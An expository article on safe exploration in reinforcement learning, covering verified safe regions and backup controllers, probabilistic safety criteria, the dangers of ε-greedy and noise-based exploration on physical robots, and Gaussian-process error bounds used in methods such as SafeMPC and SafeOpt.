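# Safe exploration with learned models: keeping reinforcement learning agents within a verified safe region

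## What it means for a learning agent to stay safe

Reinforcement learning finds a control strategy by trial and error. An agent, the program in control, acts on a system, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A bad trial does no harm in a simulator, but on a robot, a car or a gas turbine it can wreck the machine or hurt someone. The agent still has to try unfamiliar actions to learn anything new. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering that experience without breaking a safety constraint at any point during learning.

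One line of research uses a learned model, which estimates from data how the machine responds to commands and includes a bound on its own error. The agent may take an action only if, under every model consistent with the data, it can still return to a region that engineers have verified as safe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) gives the example of a flying robot that starts by hovering, then flies slowly enough that it can always stop for an obstacle, and flies fast only after it has learned how it behaves. Berkenkamp distinguishes this from the problem of a badly specified objective, where an agent would misbehave even with a perfect model. In safe exploration, the engineers can state the constraints but do not know which actions will break them.

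### States, actions and models

Take a car driving straight at a wall. Its state is whatever one needs to predict what comes next, in this case two numbers: distance to the wall and speed. Its action is the acceleration commanded for the next tenth of a second, negative for braking. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, usually written

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),

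where x is the state, u the action and w noise, such as gusts of wind, that differs from one run to the next. A policy (control engineers often say "controller") is a rule that picks an action for each state. The reward scores every step, say one point per metre covered, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

If the agent knew f, this would be an optimal control problem, but in reinforcement learning f is unknown. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from observed rewards, while model-based methods fit a learned model of f and use it to choose actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) points out that an agent with a model can anticipate a safety violation, whereas a model-free method typically has to commit several before it learns to avoid them.

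Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to use a model. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, applies only the first, observes the new state and plans again. The planning problem includes the constraints explicitly, so the controller discards any plan that would violate them.

The learned model can be wrong in ways that affect safety. Suppose the agent knows only that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 6 m/s². This is model uncertainty, and a few gentle braking tests will narrow the range. Gusts of wind are different because they will keep disturbing the car however much data the agent collects. Much of what follows depends on the agent reducing its model uncertainty without ever taking an action that would be unsafe if its guess about the model were wrong.

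### Lost before touching anything

Suppose a car is 8 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that decelerate it at exactly 5 m/s². The only constraint is that it must not hit the wall. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 10 m here, so the car will crash even if the agent brakes fully from this instant. It will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. Until then it violates no constraint, but the agent can influence only how hard it crashes.

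A state that satisfies the constraints now is recoverable only if some sequence of actions can keep the system within them from then on. For this car, recoverable means at least v²/10 metres from the wall: 2.5 m at 5 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s. Robot motion planners have long worked with the complement of this set, the states from which a collision can't be avoided. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), part of an online planning textbook, shows that this region grows with the square of the speed while the obstacle stays the same size. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines the idea for moving obstacles as well, so that it accounts for a pedestrian's motion along with the car's.

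Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one, and they class such states as unsafe. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) had earlier used the word "supercritical" for much the same thing. Its simulated gas turbine is a less obvious example than the car because nothing about it resembles momentum. The turbine has a fuel level between 0 and 1 and a "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages it when it grows too strong. At each step, the humming is roughly multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 0.5, the reward is about 3.6, well above the damage threshold of −1. Yet even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming grows sixteenfold and the reward falls below the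 threshold on the seventh step, and any other choice of actions also ends in damage.

An engineer can usually list the violations, such as hitting the wall or exceeding the damage threshold, but identifying the irrecoverable states requires knowledge of the dynamics, which the agent lacks. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m, and some states that looked recoverable are not.

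### The safe region and its backup controller

Computing every recoverable state is feasible for a car on a line but very hard for most real machines, and according to LaValle's textbook, sampling-based planners do not attempt it. The usual approach is to use a smaller set of recoverable states that someone can verify.

This is the safe region, which *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) defines as a set that contains no violation and in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call a set with this second property control invariant. The rule that supplies the action is the backup controller, and a system that starts inside the set and follows this rule never leaves. For the car facing the wall, the simplest safe region is every state with zero speed and some distance left,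 with a backup controller that keeps the brake on. For road driving, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) suggests a less trivial choice, a simple controller that holds the car near the middle of its lane at low speed.

An agent can be safe without being able to do anything useful. LaValle describes a car with no reverse gear that has driven into a dead-end alley. The car is trapped, but it can avoid a crash indefinitely by staying stopped. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its safe region would have to consist of states in motion, perhaps circling in clear air.

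The invariant set makes a finite check sufficient to show that the constraints will hold forever, which no planner can check by looking ahead indefinitely. Checking the constraints over a short horizon is not enough by itself. For example, suppose an MPC controller with a half-second horizon is driving the car at 10 m/s, 12 m from the wall. It plans to continue at full speed, because the car would travel only 5 m and break no constraint within the plan. A tenth of a second later, at 11 m, it makes the same plan. By the time a plan first reaches the wall, the car is about 5 m away and has been unable to stop in time for half a second, even though every plan it followed satisfied the constraints.

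The repair is to require that each plan end inside the safe region. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, and Koller and colleagues both build on this condition. The argument goes in two parts:

1. Over the N steps of the plan, the controller checks the constraints one step at a time. This is a finite calculation.
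2. After step N the system is in the safe region, where the backup controller keeps it for all later time. Someone proved this once, when they verified the region, and nobody has to check it again.

Together these cover every future step. A return plan is a finite sequence of control rules that provably leads back to the safe region. The horizon has to be long enough for such a plan to exist. For plans that end in a standstill, Park and colleagues require it to exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. The car at 10 m/s needs two seconds to stop, so a half-second horizon is too short. The car need not carry out its return plan. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) stress that their agent stays able to return without having to go back, which saves a great deal of time.

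### Safe with what probability, and over how long?

With a learned model the check is only as good as the bound on the model's error, and that bound comes from noisy data. Absolute safety is therefore out of reach without further assumptions. Koller and colleagues relax it as follows. A system is δ-safe under a policy if

Pr[ for all t: the state and the action satisfy their constraints ] ≥ 1 − δ.

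Because "for all t" is inside the probability, δ limits the chance of any violation during the entire operation. A guarantee of 99.9 percent safety at each step is far weaker. If failures were independent across steps, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps would be 63 percent, and a controller running at 60 steps per second takes a thousand steps in about 17 seconds.

In the setting of Prajapat and colleagues, one small δ can cover an unlimited number of steps because the noise has a known maximum size and δ limits the probability of a single event. That event is the error bound failing to contain the true dynamics at some point during learning. If the bound holds, the verified plans respect the constraints for any noise up to the maximum size. Their guarantee covers one continuous run without resets.

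Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a different criterion, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each step incurs a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d:

E[ c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … ] ≤ d.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and d = 0.05. The car approaches the wall at 10 m/s once per run. On 96 percent of runs the road is dry and the car can brake at 5 m/s². On the rest the road is damp and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The agent cannot tell in advance which it will be. A policy that starts braking 13 m from the wall never crashes. A policy that waits until 11 m earns more reward because it spends longer at full speed. It stops with a metre to spare on dry roads but hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s on damp ones. Its expected cost is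 0.04, which is within the limit, so it is the better policy under the CMDP. However, it has a 98 percent chance of at least one crash over a hundred runs, so it does not satisfy δ-safety over those runs with δ = 0.05.

The gap widens if the cost measures how severe a violation is. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a remote-controlled race car with a cost equal to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. By that measure, the damp-road crash uses up 12 percent of the car's initial energy, but the average over all runs is only about half a percent. Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee limits the expected accumulated cost, not the cost of every individual run. The guarantee does apply to every policy the agent executes while learning, whereas CMDP methods typically ensure safety only for the final policy, as Prajapat and colleagues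 note.

Several recent papers try to close the gap from the CMDP side. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that a budget set at the start lets low-cost early steps offset dangerous later ones, and harmless runs offset harmful ones. A robot that has just rolled into a narrow passage full of people should have to meet a limit from there onwards, whatever its average looked like at the start. They therefore limit expected future cost after every history the policy can reach, though this is still a constraint on an expectation. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sum with the largest cost along the run, which is much closer to "never enter this region". According to the paper, this condition is hard to evaluate and can be pessimistic, and the method uses an expected version instead for noisy systems.

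Expected cost is a sensible criterion for things that add up, like energy or wear. It is the wrong criterion for a collision that ends the experiment, and methods built around a safe region and return plans generally aim for δ-safety.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent starts with some prior knowledge. It needs this because, as Berkenkamp notes, without any assumptions about the system, the very first action may already violate a constraint. For example, an agent in a moving car that doesn't know which pedal is the brake can't be sure that pressing either one is safe, because it has no data to rule out that the pedal is the accelerator. Pressing neither pedal is also an action, and it is a bad one if the car is on a downhill slope.

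Data alone would not keep the agent safe either. If it has tested the brakes at 5 m/s and 6 m/s, it can infer how they behave at 5.5 m/s only by assuming that their behavior varies smoothly with speed. Koller and colleagues split the dynamics into a prior model, perhaps from textbook physics, and an unknown error. They note that reliable estimates are in general impossible if the error can be an arbitrary function, so they assume a limit on its complexity. This lets them bound the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. They also assume that a safe region and a backup controller are available from the start. Vignola and colleagues similarly assume a prior model with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that meets the cost limit under all dynamics within that error. For the race car, they calibrated the model with recorded drives before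 any online learning.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the prior knowledge each family of methods requires and the guarantees it can provide. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little beyond a reward and a definition of states and actions, but its guarantees are listed as "none intrinsic".

I think we can assume a safe initial controller without assuming the problem away because, as Berkenkamp argues, that controller can perform as poorly as one likes. Leaving the car parked would do. Hans and colleagues observe that industrial plants often already have a basic controller, which may serve as the backup if it acts safely. But such a policy is certified only for a small part of the state space, and the data it generates cover little else. To find out whether a fast approach to the wall is safe, the agent may first have to practise slower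 approaches that it would never choose for their reward, to learn how the car recovers.

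## Why ε-greedy exploration is unsafe on physical robots

The simplest way to make an agent try unfamiliar actions is to have it act at random now and then. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate Q(x, u) of the total future reward that follows action u in state x. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another action was better, so the ε-greedy rule mixes in some chance:

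- with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest Q(x, u);
- with probability ε, take any available action, all equally likely.

ε-greedy exploration needs no model of the robot, and ε is often small, such as 0.05. Textbook proofs that an ε-greedy agent learns the best policy require it to try every action in every state infinitely often. It can do that only if it can always return to states it has left. Researchers call this property ergodicity. In an ergodic environment, the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy. Simulators are usually ergodic because a reset puts the agent back at the start after every crash.

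Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that authors treat ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They describe ergodicity informally as the assumption that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much, and a crashed robot helicopter cannot put itself back in the air.

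Even a little randomness can crash the car from the previous section. Suppose the agent has learned to approach the wall at 10 m/s and brake fully from exactly 10 m, which earns the most reward. Ten times a second, it chooses among five acceleration commands, one of which is full braking. Stopping takes 20 steps with no margin, so a single wrong command makes the car hit the wall, even if only gently. With ε = 0.05, each step has a 4 percent chance of a wrong command, and the car crashes on 56 percent of its approaches. Some algorithms, such as SARSA, account for their own random actions and would eventually learn to brake earlier, but they would learn this by crashing.

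### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration as keeping the way home open. The agent starts in a home state and explores, and at some random moment T its operators recall it. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

Pr[ the agent gets back to the home state after the recall at time T ] ≥ δ.

The probability covers both randomness in the dynamics and the agent's uncertainty about the true dynamics. Their δ is the probability of success, so a value of 0.98 is cautious, whereas Koller and colleagues define δ as the probability of failure.

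They give counterexamples to three definitions that look simpler. One is to forbid a list of unsafe states and actions. This fails when an action carries a small risk each time, because taking it once may be acceptable while repeating it forever leads to certain ruin. Safety then depends on the whole policy. (Methods that assume bounded noise, such as that of Prajapat and colleagues, avoid this problem and can still use safe sets.)

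It is also not enough for some return policy to exist under each possible model. Suppose the agent can step to a place from which the way back is either up or left, with even odds, and it can't tell which. A return policy exists in each case, but no single policy works in both, so Moldovan and Abbeel regard the step as unsafe. A third approach, planning with the average of the possible models, can also fail. They construct a case in which a policy is safe under the average but unsafe under the belief that produced it.

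Enforcing δ-safety exactly is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm even for deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists. With one known model, the task reduces to planning problems that linear programming solves efficiently, so the difficulty is finding one policy that is good enough across many possible models.

They work around this by planning with the average model and subtracting a penalty for every uncertain transition, which gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home. A policy that passes this stricter test is safe under the agent's beliefs, though the test also rejects some safe policies. In one of their grid worlds, a move east leaves a way back with probability 0.8. The method overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two, so it allows the move only when δ, the required probability of getting home, is 0.6 or lower.

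Moldovan and Abbeel's largest experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many moves were one-way. They compared their safe explorer with one adapted from R-max, an algorithm that adds a bonus reward to poorly known transitions and so steers the rover toward them. The R-max explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. They measured learning by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of each rover's height map fell. It fell by 3,214 for the unconstrained explorer, 7,680 for the safe one at δ = 0.98, and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. Planning took longer with the safety constraint, about 5.9 seconds per step at δ = 0.98 against 1.6 seconds without it. A constraint based on the uncorrected average model did as badly as no constraint.

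Where mistakes are permanent, the return condition can increase how much an agent learns. It can also be too strict, since the rover learned far more with the condition set at 0.70 than at 0.98. The guarantee depends on whether the agent's prior beliefs about the terrain are right.

### How long a random explorer survives

Suppose that, on average, a fraction p of random actions are irrecoverable in the states an ε-greedy robot visits, and that its greedy actions are all safe. Each step then has a probability εp of ending the experiment. If steps are independent, the probability of surviving N of them is

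(1 − εp)ᴺ.

If ε = 0.05 and p = 0.001, only one random action in a thousand is fatal. A robot controlled at 50 steps per second takes 180,000 steps in an hour. Its chance of surviving the hour is (1 − 0.00005)¹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. Half of these robots would be lost within the first five minutes.

Real risks are less uniform. The car has p = 0 when it is 100 m from the wall and p = 0.8 in its last 10 m, so the overall risk depends on how much time the greedy policy spends close to states from which the car cannot recover. A policy that maximises speed will often spend a lot of time there.

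A common refinement is to reduce ε as the agent learns, for instance to 1/t at step t. The survival probability is then the product of the terms (1 − p/t), which shrinks roughly like N⁻ᵖ. With p = 0.001, the robot now survives the hour with probability 0.987, but only because it hardly explores. It takes about 13 random actions in the hour, most of them in the first minute. With p = 0.1, the probability of survival is only 0.28.

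If the probability p that a random action is irrecoverable stays above some fixed positive value, the robot is certain to be lost eventually, even when the exploration rate decays as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot never stops taking random actions, and each one has at least that minimum risk. A faster schedule such as 1/t² leaves a positive chance of surviving forever, but the robot then takes fewer than two random actions on average in its entire life. The convergence proofs no longer apply, because they require endless exploration. Since endless exploration makes a crash certain, changing the schedule cannot resolve the conflict. The agent has to bring p to zero, which means knowing which actions are irrecoverable before it takes them.

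### Wear from reversing the motors

Random actions can also ruin a robot that never crashes. Successive random actions in ε-greedy exploration are independent, so a motor may get full power forwards at one step and full power backwards at the next. The teeth in a gearbox have a small gap between them, called backlash. When the motor's torque changes direction, the teeth separate, cross the gap and strike on the other side.

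Researchers at TU Delft studied this problem on Leo, a small two-legged robot that learns to walk. In Meijdam (2013), *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, Leo walks for more than eight hours under a preprogrammed controller, but its gearboxes fail after about five minutes when it learns from scratch. The part that usually breaks is a 45-tooth aluminium gear.

Meijdam tested the effect of reversals on real gearboxes, mounted on a bench with a pendulum in place of a leg. Meijdam drove three of them with a voltage drawn at random from seven levels every 0.05 seconds, which reversed the motor about eight times a second. They failed after 3.1 to 3.7 hours. For two others, the voltage could change by only one level at a time, and both were still working when Meijdam stopped the test after 17 hours. The test covered only five gearboxes, but the difference in lifetime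 was large.

The bench test also shows that random reversals cannot be the main reason for Leo's five-minute lifespan, because the gearboxes lasted for hours under conditions that should have been harsher than Leo's. Meijdam concludes that random motion contributes little to the robot's early failures. Falls and footsteps strain the gears too, and according to earlier work Meijdam cites, Leo has to fall about 5,000 times to learn a stable gait.

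Meijdam's remedy was an algorithm called PADA (previous action-dependent action), which allows each motor command to differ from the last by at most one level. In a simulation of Leo, it raised the predicted time to gear failure from 362 seconds to about 39,000, a factor of 108, without significantly reducing walking performance or changing the fall rate. The prediction is rough, because Meijdam's best estimate of gear life was too low by a factor of about 40 in bench tests.

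*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) then compared nine exploration rules on Leo, counting falls as well as gear wear. The comparison was done entirely in simulation because trials on the real robot would have kept damaging it. Each rule had 50 independent runs with the SARSA algorithm, and the reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking. A fatigue of 1 means one worn-out gear, so the fatigue column gives roughly the number of gear replacements during learning. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

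| Rule | How it chooses a motor command | Gear fatigue | Falls | Return (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Best estimate, no added randomness | 69 ± 34 | 1,984 ± 241 | 1,908 ± 193 |
| ε-greedy | Any command at random on 5% of steps | 79 ± 21 | 3,529 ± 351 | 2,109 ± 122 |
| PADA | Always within one level of the last command | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 5,099 ± 399 | 1,824 ± 180 |
| PADA-2 | Always within two levels | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 2,962 ± 206 | 1,930 ± 150 |
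| OU | Best estimate plus time-correlated noise on every step | 58 ± 2 | 15,919 ± 144 | 3,501 ± 110 |
| ε-PADA | Random but within one level of the last command, on 5% of steps | 55 ± 22 | 2,478 ± 294 | 2,193 ± 129 |
| ε-OU | Time-correlated noise on 5% of steps | 63 ± 31 | 2,098 ± 246 | 2,012 ± 154 |
| OU-PADA | PADA's limit plus time-correlated noise | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 12,435 ± 227 | 2,811 ± 174 |
| AC-OU | Noisy drift from the last command on 5% of steps | 50 ± 22 | 2,348 ± 288 | 1,951 ± 176 |

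No rule did best on both kinds of damage. PADA nearly eliminated gear wear but caused more falls than ε-greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor immediately, which PADA forbids. Allowing two levels of change cut the falls by about 40 percent but more than doubled the wear.

Removing random actions does not make learning safe. In the greedy row, the simulated Leo took no random actions but still fell almost 2,000 times and wore out its gears about as fast as under ε-greedy. An agent that has not yet learned to walk falls even when it takes the actions it estimates to be best.

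### Does smoother noise help?

The remedy that the Delft group proposed is to make successive disturbances resemble each other. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) process, the source of the time-correlated noise in the table, does this by updating the previous disturbance instead of drawing a new one:

nₖ = nₖ₋₁ + θ(μ − nₖ₋₁) + σgₖ.

Here gₖ is a fresh Gaussian random number, σ sets how much the disturbance changes at each step, and θ sets how strongly it is pulled back to its mean μ. When θ is small, the disturbance drifts slowly and keeps the same sign for many steps.

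In the first proposition attached to the doctoral thesis *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, Koryakovskiy (2018) claims that time-correlated action selection is safer than ε-greedy for learning on a physical robot. The evidence comes from the simulations in the table. OU noise applied on 5 percent of steps reduced falls by about 40 percent compared with ε-greedy, while fatigue and return stayed within the margin of error, so Koryakovskiy recommends ε-OU over ε-greedy. But the same noise applied on every step produced four and a half times as many falls as ε-greedy, along with the highest return of any rule. The proposition therefore holds for only some time-correlated rules.

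Even the favourable comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. An ε-greedy random action replaces the greedy command with any voltage between −10.7 and 10.7 V, whereas the ε-OU rule adds a disturbance to the greedy command. With the published settings, that disturbance is typically just under 5 V once the process has settled, and it takes about half a minute to fade. Its smaller size may partly explain the lower number of falls. The slow fading probably also explains why continuous OU noise was so harmful, since the noise can push a joint the same way for many seconds.

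More recent work shows the same trade-off on other machines. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent noise, also called white noise, is still the common choice in deep reinforcement learning. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) compared white noise with pink noise (moderately correlated over time) and red noise (strongly correlated). They first drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. Going from white to red noise cut the jerkiness of the commands 19-fold, but the gripper's average maximum distance from its starting point rose from 24.5 cm to 61.4 cm. Correlated noise moves the gripper farther because its steps cancel out less. Fifty independent steps of equal size end about seven step lengths from the start, compared with fifty if they all go in the same direction.

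In 6,000 training runs on four simulated arm and hand tasks, López and Cruz found that red noise produced about a third as much jerk as white noise and reached the same final success rate. They recommend it as the default for robots that learn with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their current policy would not have chosen. The results are good evidence that red noise makes commands smoother, but not that it reduces accidents. López and Cruz computed jerk from the commands and left tests on a physical robot to future work. They also note that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. An arm that moves over this wider area is more likely to hit a person or a wall inside it.

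Smooth commands can still make a robot fall, because a fall depends on where the commands take the robot. Predicting that requires the robot's dynamics, which none of these noise rules use. Changing the noise can raise or lower p in the survival formula, but none of these rules brings it to zero.

### No check for a way back

Robots with continuous commands usually explore with Gaussian noise instead of ε-greedy. At each step, the agent adds a random number to its preferred command, so small deviations are common and large ones are rare. This is gentler than ε-greedy, but the agent still has some chance of choosing any command within the motor's range, including commands from which the robot cannot recover. Reducing the noise lowers this risk but does not guarantee that it stays below a given limit.

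A recovery policy does not necessarily fix this. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses one alongside its main policy and tests robustness by adding Gaussian noise to both policies' actions on a simulated two-legged runner. Average falls during training rose from 164 with no added noise to 388 at a standard deviation of 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery actions. The number of falls varied greatly between runs.

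Optimistic explorers such as R-max choose unfamiliar actions on purpose, but like ε-greedy and Gaussian noise, they don't check whether the agent could get back. Optimism may even be worse near a one-way step, because a random explorer takes the step only by accident, while an optimistic one heads for it whenever the other side is unexplored, as the crater was in the Mars simulation.

ε-greedy can work on a real robot if the engineers make almost every action survivable. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kg for this purpose, with large motors for its size and joint limits that prevent the legs from hitting each other. It learned to walk from scratch within about an hour using SARSA and ε = 0.255, far more randomness than Leo had. Each action was a half-second leg movement designed in advance. Five runs of 80 minutes contain 48,000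 such choices, roughly 12,000 of them random, and the robot learned a slow but competent walk in every run.

During development, Lupu and colleagues still saw worn feet, a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings and damaged plastic gears, mostly from ground impacts, joint loads and accumulated stress. A leg broke during one learning experiment, possibly because a screw was missing, and they repaired it within ten minutes. For a second algorithm, they cut the initial period of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to spare the robot. In their view, the safety requirement constrains either the robot's design or the algorithm. Cheap printed legs and a flat floor keep p very low for the Open Ant, but nobody can build a helicopter or a road car that survives every possible command.

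One algorithmic fix is to allow random actions only where they are harmless. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) tried this in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, using small simulated grids with a moving obstacle. They let an agent collide freely in a practice grid, then trained a classifier to recognise states that could lead to a collision within two steps. In new grids, the agent explored with ε-greedy until the classifier flagged such a state, then switched to a fixed safe policy. It had significantly fewer collisions than an agent using ε-greedy alone.

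Two steps of warning are enough in a grid where the agent can stop at any time, but not for a car that needs two seconds to brake. The classifier was also right only 92 percent of the time, with no bound on its error in states unlike those it was trained on.

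## Learning a model that bounds its own error

To verify an action before taking it, an agent needs a prediction of the next state and a bound on the prediction's error that holds even in states it has not visited.

Koller and colleagues, whose algorithm is called SafeMPC, write the dynamics as the sum of the prior model h and its unknown error g:

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u).

In their pendulum simulation, h is a linear approximation that omits friction and uses too low a mass, so g contains whatever those simplifications leave out. The agent learns only g. After each step, it subtracts h's prediction from the state it observed, and the difference is a noisy measurement of g at the input z = (x, u).

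### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, the values of g at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. A kernel k(z, z′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = v · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The variance v reflects how large the errors are likely to be. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before a measurement at one reveals little about the other.

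Suppose the agent has n measurements, collected in a vector y, with noise of standard deviation λ. The distribution of g at a new input z is then normal, with mean and variance

μ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z).

K is the matrix of covariances between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and kₙ(z) lists the covariances between z and each measured input. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(z, z) and falls when there are data near z.

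Take the car again. Its prior model has the brakes decelerating it at 5 m/s² at every speed, and g is the error in that figure, which may vary with speed. The kernel has variance 1 and length-scale 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the agent has tested the brakes once, at 5 m/s. If z is the difference from that speed in m/s, the formula reduces to

σ²(z) = 1 − exp(−z²) / 1.01.

The standard deviation is about 0.10 at z = 0, 0.80 at z = 1 and 1.00 at z = 3. If the test gave 4.5 m/s², the model predicts 4.5 at 5 m/s and 4.7 at 6 m/s. At 8 m/s it predicts almost exactly the prior, 5.0, because the test provides almost no information about that speed.

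Repeating the test at 5 m/s barely reduces the uncertainty at other speeds, so the agent has to try new speeds to learn about them. A million tests at 5 m/s would lower the standard deviation at 6 m/s only from 0.797 to 0.795, whereas one extra test at 7 m/s would cut it to 0.60. The formula for σ² also does not include the measured values y, so a surprising measurement shifts the prediction without making the model any less certain, which becomes a problem when the kernel is wrong.

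### From a standard deviation to a guarantee

The safety check needs a confidence bound,

|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ βσ(z),

that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Prajapat and colleagues take the scaling factor β from a theorem in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. For a single output, it is

β = B + (R/λ) · √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of g in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a class of functions consisting of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, and the limits of those sums. The norm measures both size and roughness. With the kernel above, a function's absolute value never exceeds its norm. An error that changes from +1 to −1 needs a norm of at least 1.4 if the change occurs over a speed range of 3 m/s, 2.3 over 1 m/s, and 20 over 0.1 m/s. Assuming a small B therefore rules out large errors and ones that change sharply.

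R is the true noise level, meaning that large disturbances are no more likely than under a Gaussian with standard deviation R. If R equals the λ used in the model, the factor R/λ is 1. If engineers underestimate the noise by a factor of three, R/λ is 3 and the second term has to triple.

The information gain γ = ½ ln det(I + K/λ²) measures how much the measurements reduce uncertainty about g. It grows as the agent collects more of them, especially in new places. Each measurement also brings noise that can distort the estimate, so β grows too.

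The permitted failure probability δ enters β only through a logarithm, so requiring more confidence increases β fairly little. After one brake test, with B = 1, R = λ and δ = 0.01, γ is 2.31 and β is 4.7. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises β to 5.8.

More data usually tighten the error bound, even though β rises. After 100 tests at 5 m/s, β is 5.3, but σ at that speed has dropped to 0.01, so the bound shrinks from 0.47 to 0.05 m/s².

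### Why it must hold everywhere and always

Two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of cases at one input chosen in advance, provided g is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A planner instead chooses inputs by searching many candidate actions for the best one, which favours places where the model is too optimistic. If the intervals at 20 inputs each failed independently with a probability of 4.6 percent, the chance of at least one failure would be 61 percent.

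The same problem arises over time. The agent refits the model as data arrive and uses the new fit to decide where to go next, so a bound that could fail afresh at each update would eventually fail. The agent also controls only one real machine, with one fixed g. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a bound that holds for all inputs and all times at once, with the probability taken over noise in the data, not over a random choice of function.

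With such a bound, the agent never has to discard an earlier one. Prajapat and colleagues define the permitted models as all functions that lie within the bounds from every update so far. New data can only remove models from this set, and with probability 1 − δ the true dynamics are never removed. If the state has several components, each gets its own Gaussian process and an equal share of δ.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of SafeMPC with a slightly weaker requirement. The bound must hold at only a finite number of inputs per time step, but still jointly over the whole operation. It covers a single prediction step, so errors over several steps need separate treatment.

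### The β that experiments use

In their theory, Koller and colleagues use an older formula for β that replaces γ with the largest information gain any n measurements could provide. This maximum is NP-hard to compute exactly and does not depend on the data the agent actually has. In their experiments, they fix β = 2 because the theoretical value "can be conservative".

The brake example shows why they might want a smaller β. At 8 m/s, β = 4.7 allows a deceleration as low as 0.3 m/s², which is hardly braking, while β = 2 gives a worst case of 3.0 m/s². The theoretical bound is even looser here than the assumption behind it, since B = 1 already implies an error of at most 1 m/s² and a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

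Fixing β = 2 gives up the formal guarantee. SafeMPC's safety proof requires a β for which the confidence bound holds, and the theory does not show that 2 is large enough. The simulated pendulum results are evidence that the method can work, but the stated probability of safety does not apply to them.

This practice is common. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) lists SafeMPC among several control methods that choose a constant β ad hoc. Fiedler and colleagues later critiqued SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller on a real machine. SafeOpt models a performance score as a function of the controller's settings and uses the same kind of confidence bound, with the score in place of g. It tries only settings whose lower confidence bound is above a safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues found implementations with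 β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and knew of none that used the theoretical value.

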